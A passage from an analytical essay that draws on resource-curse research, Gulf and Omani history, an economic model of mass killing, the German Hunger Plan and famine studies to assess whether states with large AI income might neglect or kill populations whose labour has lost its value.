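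Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year until 1918. For decades after that, a few large Western companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept most of the profit. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments in the developing world took over the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

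From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil moved from dictatorship to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 worth of oil per person as producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic. They also criticise studies that compare an oil state only with its own past. Oil states on average became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more, so such studies miss oil's effect.

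This is a strong reply to Haber and Menaldo on the timing, but the size of the effect is less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If they date the change to 1984 instead of 1980, the drop is 4.7 points. They believe such models understate the harm, because oil seems to prolong dictatorships without damaging existing democracies, and the models average the two together. They also admit they cannot prove that government control of the profits caused the change.

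If they are right about the cause, the intelligence curse is mainly a danger for the United States, China and any other state that collects a large AI income. Oil had little effect on how countries were governed while foreign companies kept the money. Most governments do not have a leading AI company to tax, and they could not seize one as the oil states seized oil companies in the 1970s, because the models and data centres would be abroad. They would lose the taxes that workers pay and get no AI income in return, so they might want to support their people but be unable to pay for it.

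*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found a nontrivial link between oil and less democracy. The link varied notably between regions and between countries with different institutions.

Smith and Waldner go further and argue that the curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and long-standing dictatorships in Mexico and Indonesia gave way to elections at the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner also argue that counting each Gulf monarchy as an independent case overstates how often oil goes with monarchy. Oil and British protection helped tiny states such as Qatar survive, while larger neighbours absorbed similar sheikhdoms that had no oil. When they correct for this, they no longer find a curse. They think oil may have helped some new democracies last.

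### Countries that were democratic before the money came

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 developing countries one at a time. They compared each with a weighted mix of countries with similar earlier records but no large oil discoveries. On average, democracy in the oil countries ended up 8% below the comparison. Cameroon remained largely authoritarian when its comparison had become a democracy, while Brazil fell behind but caught up within about ten years. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change.

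This fits the idea that good institutions protect people from the resource curse, but it is weak evidence. Masi and Ricciuti dated the change from the peak of a country's oil discoveries, not from its first, because they expected rulers to tighten their hold on the remaining oil as new finds became rarer. Colombia reached that peak in 1992 and India in 1974. India also has very little oil per person, so its government has never come close to funding itself from oil.

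Guyana is a better test because its oil income is so large. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, when the country was an elected but fragile democracy of about 800,000 people. Oil now provides over 37% of government revenue and 92% of exports, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the governing party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society, and parties that were never firmly committed to democracy, rather than oil. An earlier president had suspended parliament in 2014, before the oil discovery. The opposition eventually took power and won again in 2025. Guyana's experience so far counts against the idea that oil quickly ruins a weak democracy, although a few years of revenue cannot show what happens over decades.

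Optimists cite Norway most often. Norwegian men could vote from 1898 and women from 1913, and the country set up its modern national insurance scheme in 1967, two years before the first big oil discovery. Voters, unions, courts and a competent civil service were already in place when the oil money arrived. No small group could easily take the money, and the state saved much of it in a public fund.

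Norway is a limited example because it never stopped needing its people. Oil brings in less than a third of the state's revenue, so most of the rest has to come from people who work, spend money and run businesses. Norwegians still work as the country's nurses, teachers and police, and they can go on strike. A government that tried to rule without them would lose most of its income and most of its staff. Norway shows that a working democracy can receive a large windfall and share it, but not whether the same institutions would last if the windfall were 95% of the economy and nobody's work mattered, a position no rich democracy has been in.

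van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Norway and Botswana prospered when other resource-rich countries did badly. Botswana is important here because it was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966. Geologists found diamonds there the following year. Its governments kept holding elections and spent much of the money on roads, schools and clinics. A country therefore does not have to be rich before it can use a windfall well, which is some evidence against treating poverty itself as the source of the danger. But Botswana also remained very unequal, and like Norway it still needed workers.

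### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

A country can become healthier while its people lose political influence. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Brock Smith, 2013) studied countries that were not rich in resources until they made major discoveries after 1950. Average income and education rose and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions got worse. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

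Many other statistical studies link oil to worse health and schooling. Eibl and Hertog explain that some of them compare oil states with countries that have the same income per head. Because oil can raise average income very quickly, this method may compare a country that struck oil ten years ago with one that spent a century building factories and schools. The oil state looks worse even if oil has made its people better off.

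Averages also hide large differences between oil states. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled for decades by one autocrat, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea.

| | Measure of deaths per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average in 2010 |
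|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Child mortality | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Infant mortality | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Child mortality normally means deaths before the age of five, while infant mortality means deaths before the age of one. If Eibl and Hertog have labelled the two measures correctly, the true gap is even wider than the table suggests, because Equatorial Guinea's figure excludes children who died between one and five. But the table is unfair to Equatorial Guinea because Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea did not become a major producer until the mid-1990s and so had little oil money to spend for more than half of the period. By 2010, however, it had been receiving large sums for well over a decade, and its infants were still more likely to die than the average infant in a much poorer region.

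Oman's government spent little on its people when it first had oil. The 1968 budget of Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Said hated debt and distrusted education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. He thought schooling would make people rebel, whereas the nineteenth-century rulers Paglayan studied built schools because they thought it would make people obedient.

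By then he faced a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, which had begun in 1965. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to overthrow the monarchy throughout Oman. Many of the fighters cared less about Marxism than about hunger and oppression, and they could see living standards rising in neighbouring oil states. In 1969 another group began organising in northern towns. In July 1970, soon after that group attacked army targets in the north, Qaboos overthrew his father with British help. Qaboos and the British believed that Oman had to develop to prevent a revolution.

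By 1971, total government spending had more than doubled. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Iran sent military help from late 1972, and in 1975 Qaboos still spent 45% of a far larger budget on defence and security. Oil let him pay for both soldiers and schools, and by 1976 the rebels had lost.

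Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers of oil states become generous when a mass movement threatens to take over the central government. They do not expect the same response to separatists, who are harder to win over with public services, or to rivals within the elite, whom a ruler can pay directly. The best-known threat to President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea was a failed plot by foreign mercenaries in 2004, which public services such as vaccination would not have prevented. Eibl and Hertog use archives to trace a ruler's decisions only for Oman, so the comparison with Equatorial Guinea illustrates their explanation but doesn't prove it.

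They then tested the idea on countries around the world, comparing those that faced a strong movement against the regime with a weighted mix of countries that did not. In oil-rich states where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than expected over the following 15 years. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal, but repression increased too. These improvements appeared only when the movements were left-wing, which is consistent with rulers responding to demands for redistribution.

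Countries without much oil showed no consistent improvement. Their rulers may have been just as afraid of revolt, but spending on schools left them less money for soldiers. This is a bad sign for poor countries. If AI replaces workers and governments lose the taxes those workers pay, with no income from AI, even a credible threat of revolt may lead to repression rather than better public services.

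The result for secondary schooling rests on only nine oil states, several of them close neighbours, although the findings hold when Eibl and Hertog exclude the Middle East and North Africa. Revolts also do not happen at random, and bad services may help cause them. Still, the statistics and the Omani archives support the same conclusion, and few claims about rulers' motives have both kinds of evidence.

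### If revolt became impossible

If rulers share oil money because they fear a revolution, drones and automated surveillance could remove their reason to share it. With these technologies, Sultan Said could have defeated the rebels in 1968 and kept spending 0.8% of his budget on education. His son would then have had less reason to overthrow him, and Said's British advisers would have had less reason to help the son.

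Oman's later history is more encouraging. The government went on providing good public services for decades after the left-wing movements had almost disappeared, which they had by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog attribute this to welfare programmes being hard to withdraw. People come to expect them, and a ruler who takes them away gives the opposition something to organise around.

However, the risk of stirring up opposition is itself a kind of threat. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs and an unemployment benefit, and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending. Those rulers still feared their people four decades after the Dhofar war. Nobody knows how much of Oman's welfare would survive if its rulers had nothing to fear, because they have always had something to fear.

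If habit does preserve welfare, a country that builds hospitals and pensions before AI makes revolt hopeless may keep them. A country that has not built them by then might never do so, because its rulers would no longer face the threat of revolt that moved Qaboos. On this reasoning the poorest countries would suffer most, since many of them have the least welfare to preserve.

### The Gulf monarchies

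Citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive far more from the state than their work brings in. Eibl observes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East and North Africa* that all the Gulf regimes with abundant resources and scarce labour have built generous welfare systems. Citizens typically get free schooling and health care, help with housing and a good chance of a government job, and they pay almost no income tax. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen.

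The migrants provide a great deal of labour but have few rights. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to live in the country traditionally depended on one employer, who could often stop them from changing jobs. Several governments have loosened these rules, but migrants still cannot vote, generally cannot form independent unions, and may face deportation if they strike.

Doha's citizens are better protected than the migrants who work there as builders and cleaners, so states cannot be looking after people only because they need their work. The migrants are less protected because the Gulf states need them as a group but can replace almost any one of them with another recruit from South Asia or Africa. Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you are needed therefore holds only for people the state would find hard to replace.

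Citizens are also few, so supporting them is cheap relative to the oil income. They often have family or tribal ties to officials and officers, and rulers present themselves as their protectors. They could cause serious trouble if the ruling family abandoned them. None of this depends on citizens being productive workers, so these states are the best existing evidence that people can live well without having much economic value to their government.

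The arrangement also gives rulers a reason to keep the number of citizens small. When citizens share a large state income that they don't have to earn, a government can save money by having fewer of them. Gulf states seldom grant citizenship to foreigners, however long they stay. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. Its government says it is correcting fraud and errors, but each person who loses citizenship also loses a claim on the state.

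The Gulf helps show which countries might suffer first, because the two pressures are unusually distinct there. If robots could build towers and clean hotels, rulers might keep supporting their citizens but stop issuing work visas. Domestic pressure would be mild, and the loss would fall on families in countries such as Nepal, Bangladesh and Kenya that live on money sent home. That would be a version of the caste system by country of birth that Drago and Laine fear.

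### How far AI income would resemble oil income

Oil states depend on people in ways that a state with labour-replacing AI might not.

| | Oil states today | States with a large AI income |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Few in the oilfields, but many in hospitals, shops and building | Possibly very few |
| Soldiers and officials | Human, sometimes foreign | Could be mostly machines |
| Customers | Mainly buyers abroad | Buyers abroad, domestic firms and other AI systems |
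| Protection from invasion | Often a powerful ally | Their own AI weapons, if strong enough |
| Size of the income | Large per person in only a few countries | Could exceed the whole of today's economy |
| How long it lasts | Until the oil or the demand runs out | No obvious end |

The most important difference is probably that oil states still need soldiers and officials. Obiang can neglect most of his people, but he has to look after his guards unless machines replace them.

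People in some countries have also benefited because oil will not last. Saudi Arabia has spent the past decade preparing for lower oil income, and its government has allowed women to drive and encouraged them to take paid jobs. The share of Saudi women in the workforce roughly doubled within a few years. A government that expected its AI income to last forever would have no such reason to develop its people's abilities.

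A larger income makes generosity easier to afford, but it also makes power more valuable to whoever holds it. The largest oil incomes per person have mostly gone to countries with few citizens, where generosity costs little, and AI could make it similarly affordable in far more countries. By the earlier calculations, the cost of citizens' bare upkeep would become trivial in an economy that kept doubling. But Masi and Ricciuti cite theoretical work in which richer resources lead rulers to spend more on staying in office. Equatorial Guinea was not short of money when its infants were dying at more than ten times Oman's rate for young children.

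Foreign customers and allies restrain oil states less reliably. Britain pushed Oman to build schools because it wanted a stable ally. Eibl and Hertog note that foreign support can also have the opposite effect by letting a ruler crush opponents without winning over the public. Buyers have rarely refused oil because of how the seller treats its people. Foreign customers and allies would have less influence over a state with its own advanced AI.

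For an oil state without advanced AI, the larger worry is protection from invasion. Iraq conquered Kuwait in a few hours in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following year, partly because the world economy needed Gulf oil. AI data centres and factories could make energy even more valuable, and a small state's army could be even weaker against a power with autonomous weapons. The Gulf's citizens might then lose the oilfields that pay for their rulers' support, even if those rulers still wanted to provide it.

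## A model of mass killing and the data behind it

A ruler with oil money and nothing to fear from the population can ignore it. Killing people is a further step, and economists have studied it much less than neglect. Anderton and Brauer (2019), in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, conservatively put deaths from mass atrocities since 1900 at about 100 million. The economic work closest to the argument about AI is *Strategic Mass Killings* by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), who model when a group that controls a state gains by killing members of a rival group. They predict that mass killings are most likely in polarised countries with large resource rents, limits on how unequally rulers can share those rents, and unproductive labour. Labour-replacing AI would make human labour less valuable and create a very large new source of rent. Esteban and colleagues wrote about oil, gas and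 diamonds, and the extension to AI below is original.

### Sharing or fighting

The model describes a country of *N* people in two groups, one of which governs. Each person produces output worth *b* a year, and the country also receives rents of *R*. The groups can live in peace or fight over the state. A war destroys output worth *d*, and whichever group holds power afterwards can shrink the other. The 2010 version of *Strategic Mass Killings* treats killing people and driving them from their homes as the same act, because both reduce the rival group's size. Each group values next year's income at a fraction *q* of this year's.

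If nothing limits what the ruling group can do, and it has *Nj* members, peace holds only if

*R* < (*d* − *bN*)(1 − *q*) + *qbNj*.

The condition is easier to interpret in a rearranged form:

(1 − *q*)(*R* + *bN* − *d*) + *qR* < *qbNj*.

The left side contains this year's income after war damage, plus the rents of later years. The right side is what the ruling group's own labour will produce in later years. Larger rents always make peace harder to keep. Labour output is on both sides because productive people make a country more valuable to seize today but also raise the future value of peace.

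The table shows what happens with different values of labour and rents in a country of 100 people, 60 of them in the ruling group, with *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 20.

| | Output per person (*b*) | Rents (*R*) | Rents must stay below | Peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive workers | 1 | 30 | 46 | Yes |
| Labour loses nine tenths of its value | 0.1 | 30 | 6.4 | No |
| Labour loses nine tenths of its value and rents shrink | 0.1 | 5 | 6.4 | Yes |
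| Output per person doubles and rents grow a hundredfold | 2 | 3,000 | 90 | No |

With rents of 30, peace breaks down once output per person falls below about 0.64, so it can fail while labour still has value. In the last row, people produce twice as much as before, but their work accounts for only about 6% of the country's income. This is roughly the hopeful scenario from the discussion of wages, in which pay doubles while the labour share collapses. Peace fails there too, and would fail even if a war in this richer country did a hundred times as much damage, because the limit on rents would then be 288. In this model, people are safe only if their labour is valuable compared with the rents, which a good wage does not guarantee.

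If labour is worth nothing, only the destruction a war would cause, *d*, can deter anyone from starting one, and *d* would have to exceed 300, or ten years of rents. Weapons that killed people but spared mines and data centres would lower *d*, so AI could weaken this deterrent as well.

The effect of patience also depends on whether workers are productive. When they are, patient groups can keep the peace, but groups that value next year's income at only half of this year's cannot, whatever the level of rents. When labour is worthless, patience makes war more attractive, because the winner will collect the rents for a long time. A far-sighted ruler would value AI income even more if it lasted longer than oil income.

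These results depend on strong assumptions, namely that each group acts like a single person and cares only about its income, and that nobody in it has friends or relatives in the other group or recoils from murder. The model identifies conditions in which killing would raise a group's income. That isn't enough to predict whether anyone would do it, since most of the world's governments have at some time had a minority whose land or money they could have taken.

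### When rulers have to share

Real rulers usually face some limits. A constitution, foreign donors or the prospect of elections may oblige them to give the other group a minimum share of the rents, which generally depends on the group's size. In the 2010 version, such limits can put the group in danger, because a brutal government that has to treat a minority better than it would like can recover the money by killing some of its members.

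In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, rents are 30 and a minority of 40 people out of 100 must receive at least half of its proportional share, or 6. If the government kills or expels 20 of them, the minority is a quarter of the remaining population and must receive only 3.75. The government gains 2.25 a year but loses the taxes those 20 people paid. At a tax rate of one fifth, the lost taxes are 4 a year if each person produces 1, and 0.4 if each produces 0.1. The government therefore has a net gain only in the second case.

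Esteban and colleagues apply this reasoning to Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling black African civilians in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, in a region of about 6.5 million people, and about 1.8 million others lost their homes. Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer while its workers remained very unproductive. Peace agreements elsewhere in the country had also raised the prospect of elections, making Darfur's people more likely to gain a share of power and of the growing oil wealth. The case fits the model well, but Esteban and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and a single case cannot confirm a theory. They also cite the sociologist Michael Mann, who concluded from many historical examples that newly democratising regimes are more likely to carry out murderous ethnic cleansing than stable authoritarian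 ones.

Dividing AI income equally among citizens would give any government the same reason the Gulf monarchies have to keep the number of citizens small. The safety of a dividend therefore depends on the rules about who counts as a citizen, and on the courts and voters who defend those rules.

Esteban and colleagues also expect mass killing in civil wars and not in wars between states because the two sides in a civil war share a budget. A German government would save nothing in transfers by killing French citizens, who have no claim on the German treasury. Between 1960 and 2000, 50 of 152 civil wars involved mass killing, compared with none of 23 interstate wars. On this evidence, people have more to fear from their own government than from a foreign one, so domestic pressure would be deadlier than foreign pressure.

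But the interstate figure covers a short and unusual period after 1945, when states rarely tried to annex and settle each other's land. The model leaves out the motive of a conqueror who wants land but has no use for its inhabitants. The 2010 version opens with Thomas Jefferson's threat to exterminate any hostile Native American tribe or drive it beyond the Mississippi. The future described in *AGI & War*, where a strong state takes a weak one's resources and runs them with machines, is closer to Jefferson's wars than to the 23 wars in the sample.

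### Oil, income and mass killing since 1960

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data from 1960 to 2007. According to a 2014 draft of the paper, a country without oil had an estimated 3.3% risk of mass killing in a given year, compared with 5.9% for a country whose oil was worth 75% of its GDP. Richer countries had a lower risk. Average income per head was $1,220 in countries with mass killings and $6,150 elsewhere.

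Oil has a sizeable effect, but oil worth 75% of GDP is an extreme case. If the risk rises in proportion to oil's value as a share of GDP, oil worth 15% of GDP would add about half a percentage point to the risk. Even at 75%, the estimate implies no mass killing in about 94 years out of 100.

Esteban and colleagues also compared ethnic groups within countries. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reports that groups were more likely to become victims if their home region had good soil or produced oil or diamonds. This supports the view that killers usually want something their victims have. Hoeffler also describes a survey in north-western Rwanda that supports this view. Researchers interviewed the inhabitants of one locality before the 1994 genocide and traced the survivors afterwards. About 5% of the population had died, although only one person had been identified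 as Tutsi, the minority that the organisers of the genocide set out to destroy. Many of the Hutu victims had owned more land than their neighbours or had a reputation as troublemakers. In an economy where labour is worthless, land would be one of the few valuable things ordinary people still had, so owning it could protect them from hunger but also expose them to attack.

Hoeffler is much more doubtful than Esteban and colleagues about the role of income, and in a review of the main statistical studies finds little robust evidence that a country's level of development affects its risk of mass killing. Rummel, who assembled one of the largest datasets on killing by governments, found no significant effect of income after controlling for other conditions. Harff found no significant effect of infant mortality, a common measure of poverty. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, using data going back to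 1820, found that the risk first rose with income and then fell, so middle-income countries were in the most danger. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant link between resources and genocide. Studies of much the same question get different results depending on the years they cover, the definition of mass killing they use and the other variables they include.

Mass killing may cause some of the poverty it is linked to, since it damages economies. Anderton and Brauer cite research in which Rwanda's output fell by 58% in the year of the genocide and took 17 years to recover. But in another study they cite, covering several countries, genocide lowered output per worker by about 10% over the following decade. A 10% loss is far too small to explain a fivefold gap in income, so most of the gap must have another source.

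Civil war is the most likely explanation for the link between poverty and mass killing. According to Hoeffler, about 93% of the mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during civil wars, and poor countries have more of these wars. Rich countries also tend to be democracies with disciplined armies and working courts, so it is hard to tell which of these traits lowers the risk. If poverty matters mainly because it leads to civil war, a peaceful poor country may be in little danger, and a rich country that fell into civil war might lose most of its advantage.

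There are too few cases to settle such questions. The Political Instability Task Force, whose data Esteban and colleagues use, counted about 50 mass killings after the Second World War, many of them in countries that had already had one. In Harff's data, a country with a previous genocide or political mass murder was more than three times as likely to have another. So few independent cases make it hard to separate the effects of oil, income, ethnic division, trade and past violence.

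Low income is also a poor proxy for what AI might do to labour. A Congolese farmer's harvest is worth few dollars on the world market, but the country would starve without its farmers. No government in the data could run the whole economy without its people, so the data don't show whether the risk under those conditions would be much higher than 5.9% or hardly different from today's.

Oil is only a partial analogy for AI income, and its location matters. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, a study of 132 countries from 1962 to 2009, found that oil windfalls intensified conflict in countries with onshore oil and reduced it in countries with offshore oil. Rebels can steal from a pipeline that crosses their territory, while income from an offshore platform goes only to the government. A guarded data centre is more like the platform, so AI income might lead to fewer civil wars and massacres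 because rebels would be too weak to start a war. But Hoeffler describes research on Africa in which governments used more violence against civilians in countries with oil, whether onshore or offshore, so a government too strong for rebels to challenge may still be dangerous to its people.

### Armed forces that do not need civilians

The argument about AI is that people are in danger when those with weapons don't need them. Research on civil wars tests this more directly than data on national income do. Armies and rebel groups often depend on civilians for food, recruits, shelter and information, so a group that kills civilians loses support it needs. Groups with money from abroad have less to lose. Hoeffler reports two studies in which rebels with foreign sponsors were more violent toward civilians, though one of the studies found that democratic sponsors reduced the violence, probably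 because human rights groups in those democracies put pressure on their governments. In Africa, countries that received more aid also produced more refugees. Aid may let an army mistreat the population, or donors may simply send money to countries in trouble.

Money from abroad seems to matter more than money from natural resources. One of the studies of rebel groups found that income from gemstones or drugs made no difference to how the groups treated civilians. If independence from the population fully explained that treatment, this income should have affected it.

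Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars and found that governments were more likely to commit mass killings when a strong guerrilla movement had wide civilian support. Governments killed these civilians to cut off the food and information they gave the guerrillas. If machines replaced guerrillas too, or made guerrilla war hopeless, this motive would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues treat a state's dependence on people as protection for those people, but this leaves out the many who have died because the state's enemy depended on them.

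### The German Hunger Plan

In the spring of 1941, as Germany prepared to invade the Soviet Union, officials of what was one of the world's leading industrial powers planned to starve tens of millions of people whom they regarded as surplus. Britain's blockade had cut off overseas grain, and Germany's leaders remembered how hunger had undermined the country in the First World War. Herbert Backe, the leading official at the food ministry, proposed to feed the army and the German population from Soviet harvests. Germany would stop food deliveries from the regions that grew more than they ate, above all Ukraine, to the regions that relied on them, which included Moscow and Leningrad. In guidelines issued that May, officials described many tens of millions of people in the regions that relied on deliveries as "superfluous", and expected them to die or move to Siberia.

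This is the closest historical match to the reasoning in the Doom argument, in which a state could make itself stronger by using the food that keeps useless people alive for something else. It also shows that people who are valuable to their own economy can be worthless to a conqueror. Many of the victims worked in large modern industries, but the planners wanted Soviet grain, oil and raw materials, and saw no need for most Soviet factories.

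The army could not carry out the plan in full. It had too few troops to seal off whole cities, residents walked into the countryside to barter for food, and the expected quick victory never came. Still, hunger killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in besieged Leningrad and many more in cities under German occupation. Prisoners of war were the most helpless because they could not leave their camps to look for food. German forces captured more than 3.3 million Soviet soldiers in 1941. In November of that year, the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, said that prisoners who did not work should starve. By February 1942, about 2 million of those captured had died.

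By then Germany was running short of workers, because the war in the east kept taking men out of its factories. Hitler agreed at the end of October 1941 that Soviet prisoners should work in Germany, but in March 1942 only about 167,000 were at work, and most of those captured in 1941 were already dead or too weak to be useful. Rations then improved somewhat and the death rate fell, although over a million more Soviet prisoners died before the war ended. Germany also brought in over 2 million Soviet civilians, most of them by force.

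The need for labour did save lives, as Harari and later writers would predict, but the survivors gained little else, since they worked as slaves on poor rations. The case also shows how badly a state can misjudge whom it will need. Within a few months, German officials wanted the labour of men they had just allowed to starve. A government that overestimated what its machines could do might make the same irreversible mistake.

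Labour shortage did not protect everyone. In November 1943, when German industry was desperate for workers, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in the Lublin district of occupied Poland in two days. The regime fed some Soviet prisoners because it needed their labour, but it ignored that need when the workers were Jews. The original choice of victims was not purely economic either. The inhabitants of Berlin and Hamburg also ate more food than they grew, but the plan existed to feed them, because Nazi beliefs about race determined who would bear Germany's grain shortage.

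The Hunger Plan was an extreme case of outside pressure, directed at people abroad who had no vote in Germany and no way to punish its leaders. But the same government also killed some of its own citizens, partly because they could not work. By August 1941 it had gassed about 70,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people, whom doctors had selected using forms that recorded what work each could do. Public anger could restrain the government a little when the victims were German. Hitler halted the gassing that month after protests by relatives and churchmen, though staff in many institutions went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

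### Famine and elections

Most people whom a state abandons would be at risk of going hungry rather than being killed directly, so research on famine is at least as relevant as research on massacres. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve when their country has enough food, because they have lost the means to obtain it. In the Bengal famine of 1943, the price of rice rose far faster than rural labourers' wages. Many labourers, fishermen and craftsmen died, while farmers who grew their own rice mostly survived. Labour-replacing AI could have the same effect, even in a year of record harvests, wherever wages fell faster than food prices.

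Sen later observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with regular elections and a reasonably free press. Newspapers report the first deaths, the opposition attacks the government, and ministers who want to keep their jobs act in time to prevent a famine. India had repeated famines under British rule and has had none on that scale since independence in 1947, although it stayed very poor for decades. When drought ruined harvests in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed millions of people on public works so they could buy food. China, whose government faced neither elections nor a free press, had the deadliest famine in history when it was about as poor as India.

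This is the best evidence that a poor country can protect people who have lost their income. Critics point to exceptions, such as the deaths from hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Far fewer people died in these cases than in the great famines, and Sen's claim still holds if "substantial" means hundreds of thousands of deaths.

The claim is weaker as a forecast about AI because famine relief normally costs little. Sen noted that famines seldom affect more than a tenth of a country's population, and that the victims' usual share of national income is only a few per cent. A government can replace that income for a season without much strain. If most people lost their wages for good, a country as poor as Congo would have to spend well over half of its output every year to replace them. Even if its voters were as determined as Maharashtra's, there might be nothing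 to distribute. Maharashtra's relief works also paid people to build roads and wells. That would make little sense if machines could do the work for less, so the government would have to give the money away.

Elections also do less to prevent hunger that never becomes news. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in the 1980s that the gap between India's ordinary death rate and China's accounted for more deaths in India every eight years or so than the whole Chinese famine had caused. Indian newspapers would have brought down a government that let millions starve in one year, but they paid little attention to children who died of poor food and dirty water. If a democracy abandoned people whom AI had made worthless to the state, it would probably do it this way, by slowly closing clinics and letting benefits fall behind the price of food.

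Democracy's record on deliberate killing is more disputed. Rummel, Harff and several others found fewer mass killings in democracies, but Esteban and colleagues found that the effect of regime type was not robust. Aydin and Gates, whose work Hoeffler summarises, argue that whether a state is classed as a democracy matters less than whether anyone can stop the head of government, and that killings happen mainly in states without constitutional checks. If so, elections alone might give a minority little protection if the majority wanted its land.

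### Goals, fears and beliefs

Political scientists and historians doubt any explanation of mass killing that begins with money. In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino agrees with the economists that mass killing is a strategy rather than an outbreak of ancient hatreds. He traces it to small groups of leaders who turn to killing when other ways to reach their goals have failed. But those goals come from the leaders' beliefs and are seldom higher rents. Some leaders wanted to remake society along communist lines, while others wanted to rid a territory of an ethnic group or defeat guerrillas.

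Scott Straus, another political scientist, asked why some African countries had genocides while others in similar trouble did not. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015) he compared Rwanda and Sudan with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal. Côte d'Ivoire had a civil war, ethnic tension and valuable cocoa land to fight over, but no genocide. Straus largely credits its first president's description of the nation as a community of many peoples. Rwanda's and Sudan's leaders had defined the state as belonging to one group. These ideas were decades old when the crises came, and they affected which policies later leaders could imagine and defend.

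Jonathan Leader Maynard argues in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) that the dangerous beliefs behind mass killing are mostly about security. Killers and their supporters come to see unarmed civilians as a deadly threat, which makes murder look like self-defence. Many feel little hatred, and some merely accept the official account of the danger or go along with it because it is convenient.

Esteban and colleagues could reply that material interests often lie behind such beliefs. They asked whether killing can be rational "independently of how these decisions had been framed", and leaders who want oilfields may well describe the people living on them as traitors. This argument fits Darfur better than the largest mass killings. Rummel attributes about three quarters of the twentieth century's killings by governments to the Soviet Union, China and Nazi Germany. None of these states lived mainly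 on resource rents, and the Soviet and Chinese famines killed millions of people whose labour the state needed.

Rents and the value of labour affect how much a government would gain or lose by killing, while beliefs determine whether its leaders consider killing at all, and whom they choose. Very few governments have killed people merely for costing money. The old and the sick cost most states far more than they contribute, yet apart from the Nazi murder of patients, hardly any modern state has set out to kill them on a large scale. Worthless labour is therefore a weak motive by itself. It is more dangerous when leaders already regard a group as enemies, because the group's labour no longer gives them a reason to hold back.

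Mass unemployment could create new enemies of this kind. People who lost their livelihoods would protest, and some would sabotage machines or join armed groups. A frightened government could come to see the unemployed of a certain region or religion as a security problem, as Maynard describes, and it would have less to lose by treating them that way.

Automation could also make the beliefs of soldiers and citizens matter less. In Bosnia and Rwanda, leaders found it hard to make regular soldiers kill civilians, and had to recruit criminals and other volunteers. Propaganda helped. David Yanagizawa-Drott found more militia violence in Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred of the Tutsi. A leader with autonomous weapons would need to persuade far fewer people. The inclusive national stories that Straus describes protect people partly because officers and ordinary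 citizens believe them too, so they would offer less protection if only the leader's beliefs mattered.

### Poor states, rich states and neglect

Poor states have the worse record of mass killing since 1960, but the model does not predict the same danger for all of them. It predicts killing where rents are large compared with the value of labour. A poor country with few minerals and no AI income would have worthless labour and very little to fight over, as in the third row of the table, and its people would be more likely to go hungry than to be massacred. The danger of deliberate killing is greatest in countries such as Sudan and Congo, which have valuable resources, a recent history of mass violence and governments that face few effective checks. AI could raise the price of Congo's cobalt and copper while making Congolese labour worthless, and under the model both changes would increase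 the risk of mass killing.

The model implies that the countries that own the AI would be at even greater risk of mass killing, because their rents would be the largest. That is hard to believe of Denmark or Canada, which have no recent civil war, no armed groups fighting for control of the state, and courts and voters that can stop a government. The equation leaves out these protections, which explain why rich oil producers such as Norway have not behaved as it would predict. But the model gives a reason to worry about a rich state that lost them, since there would be more to seize there than anywhere else.

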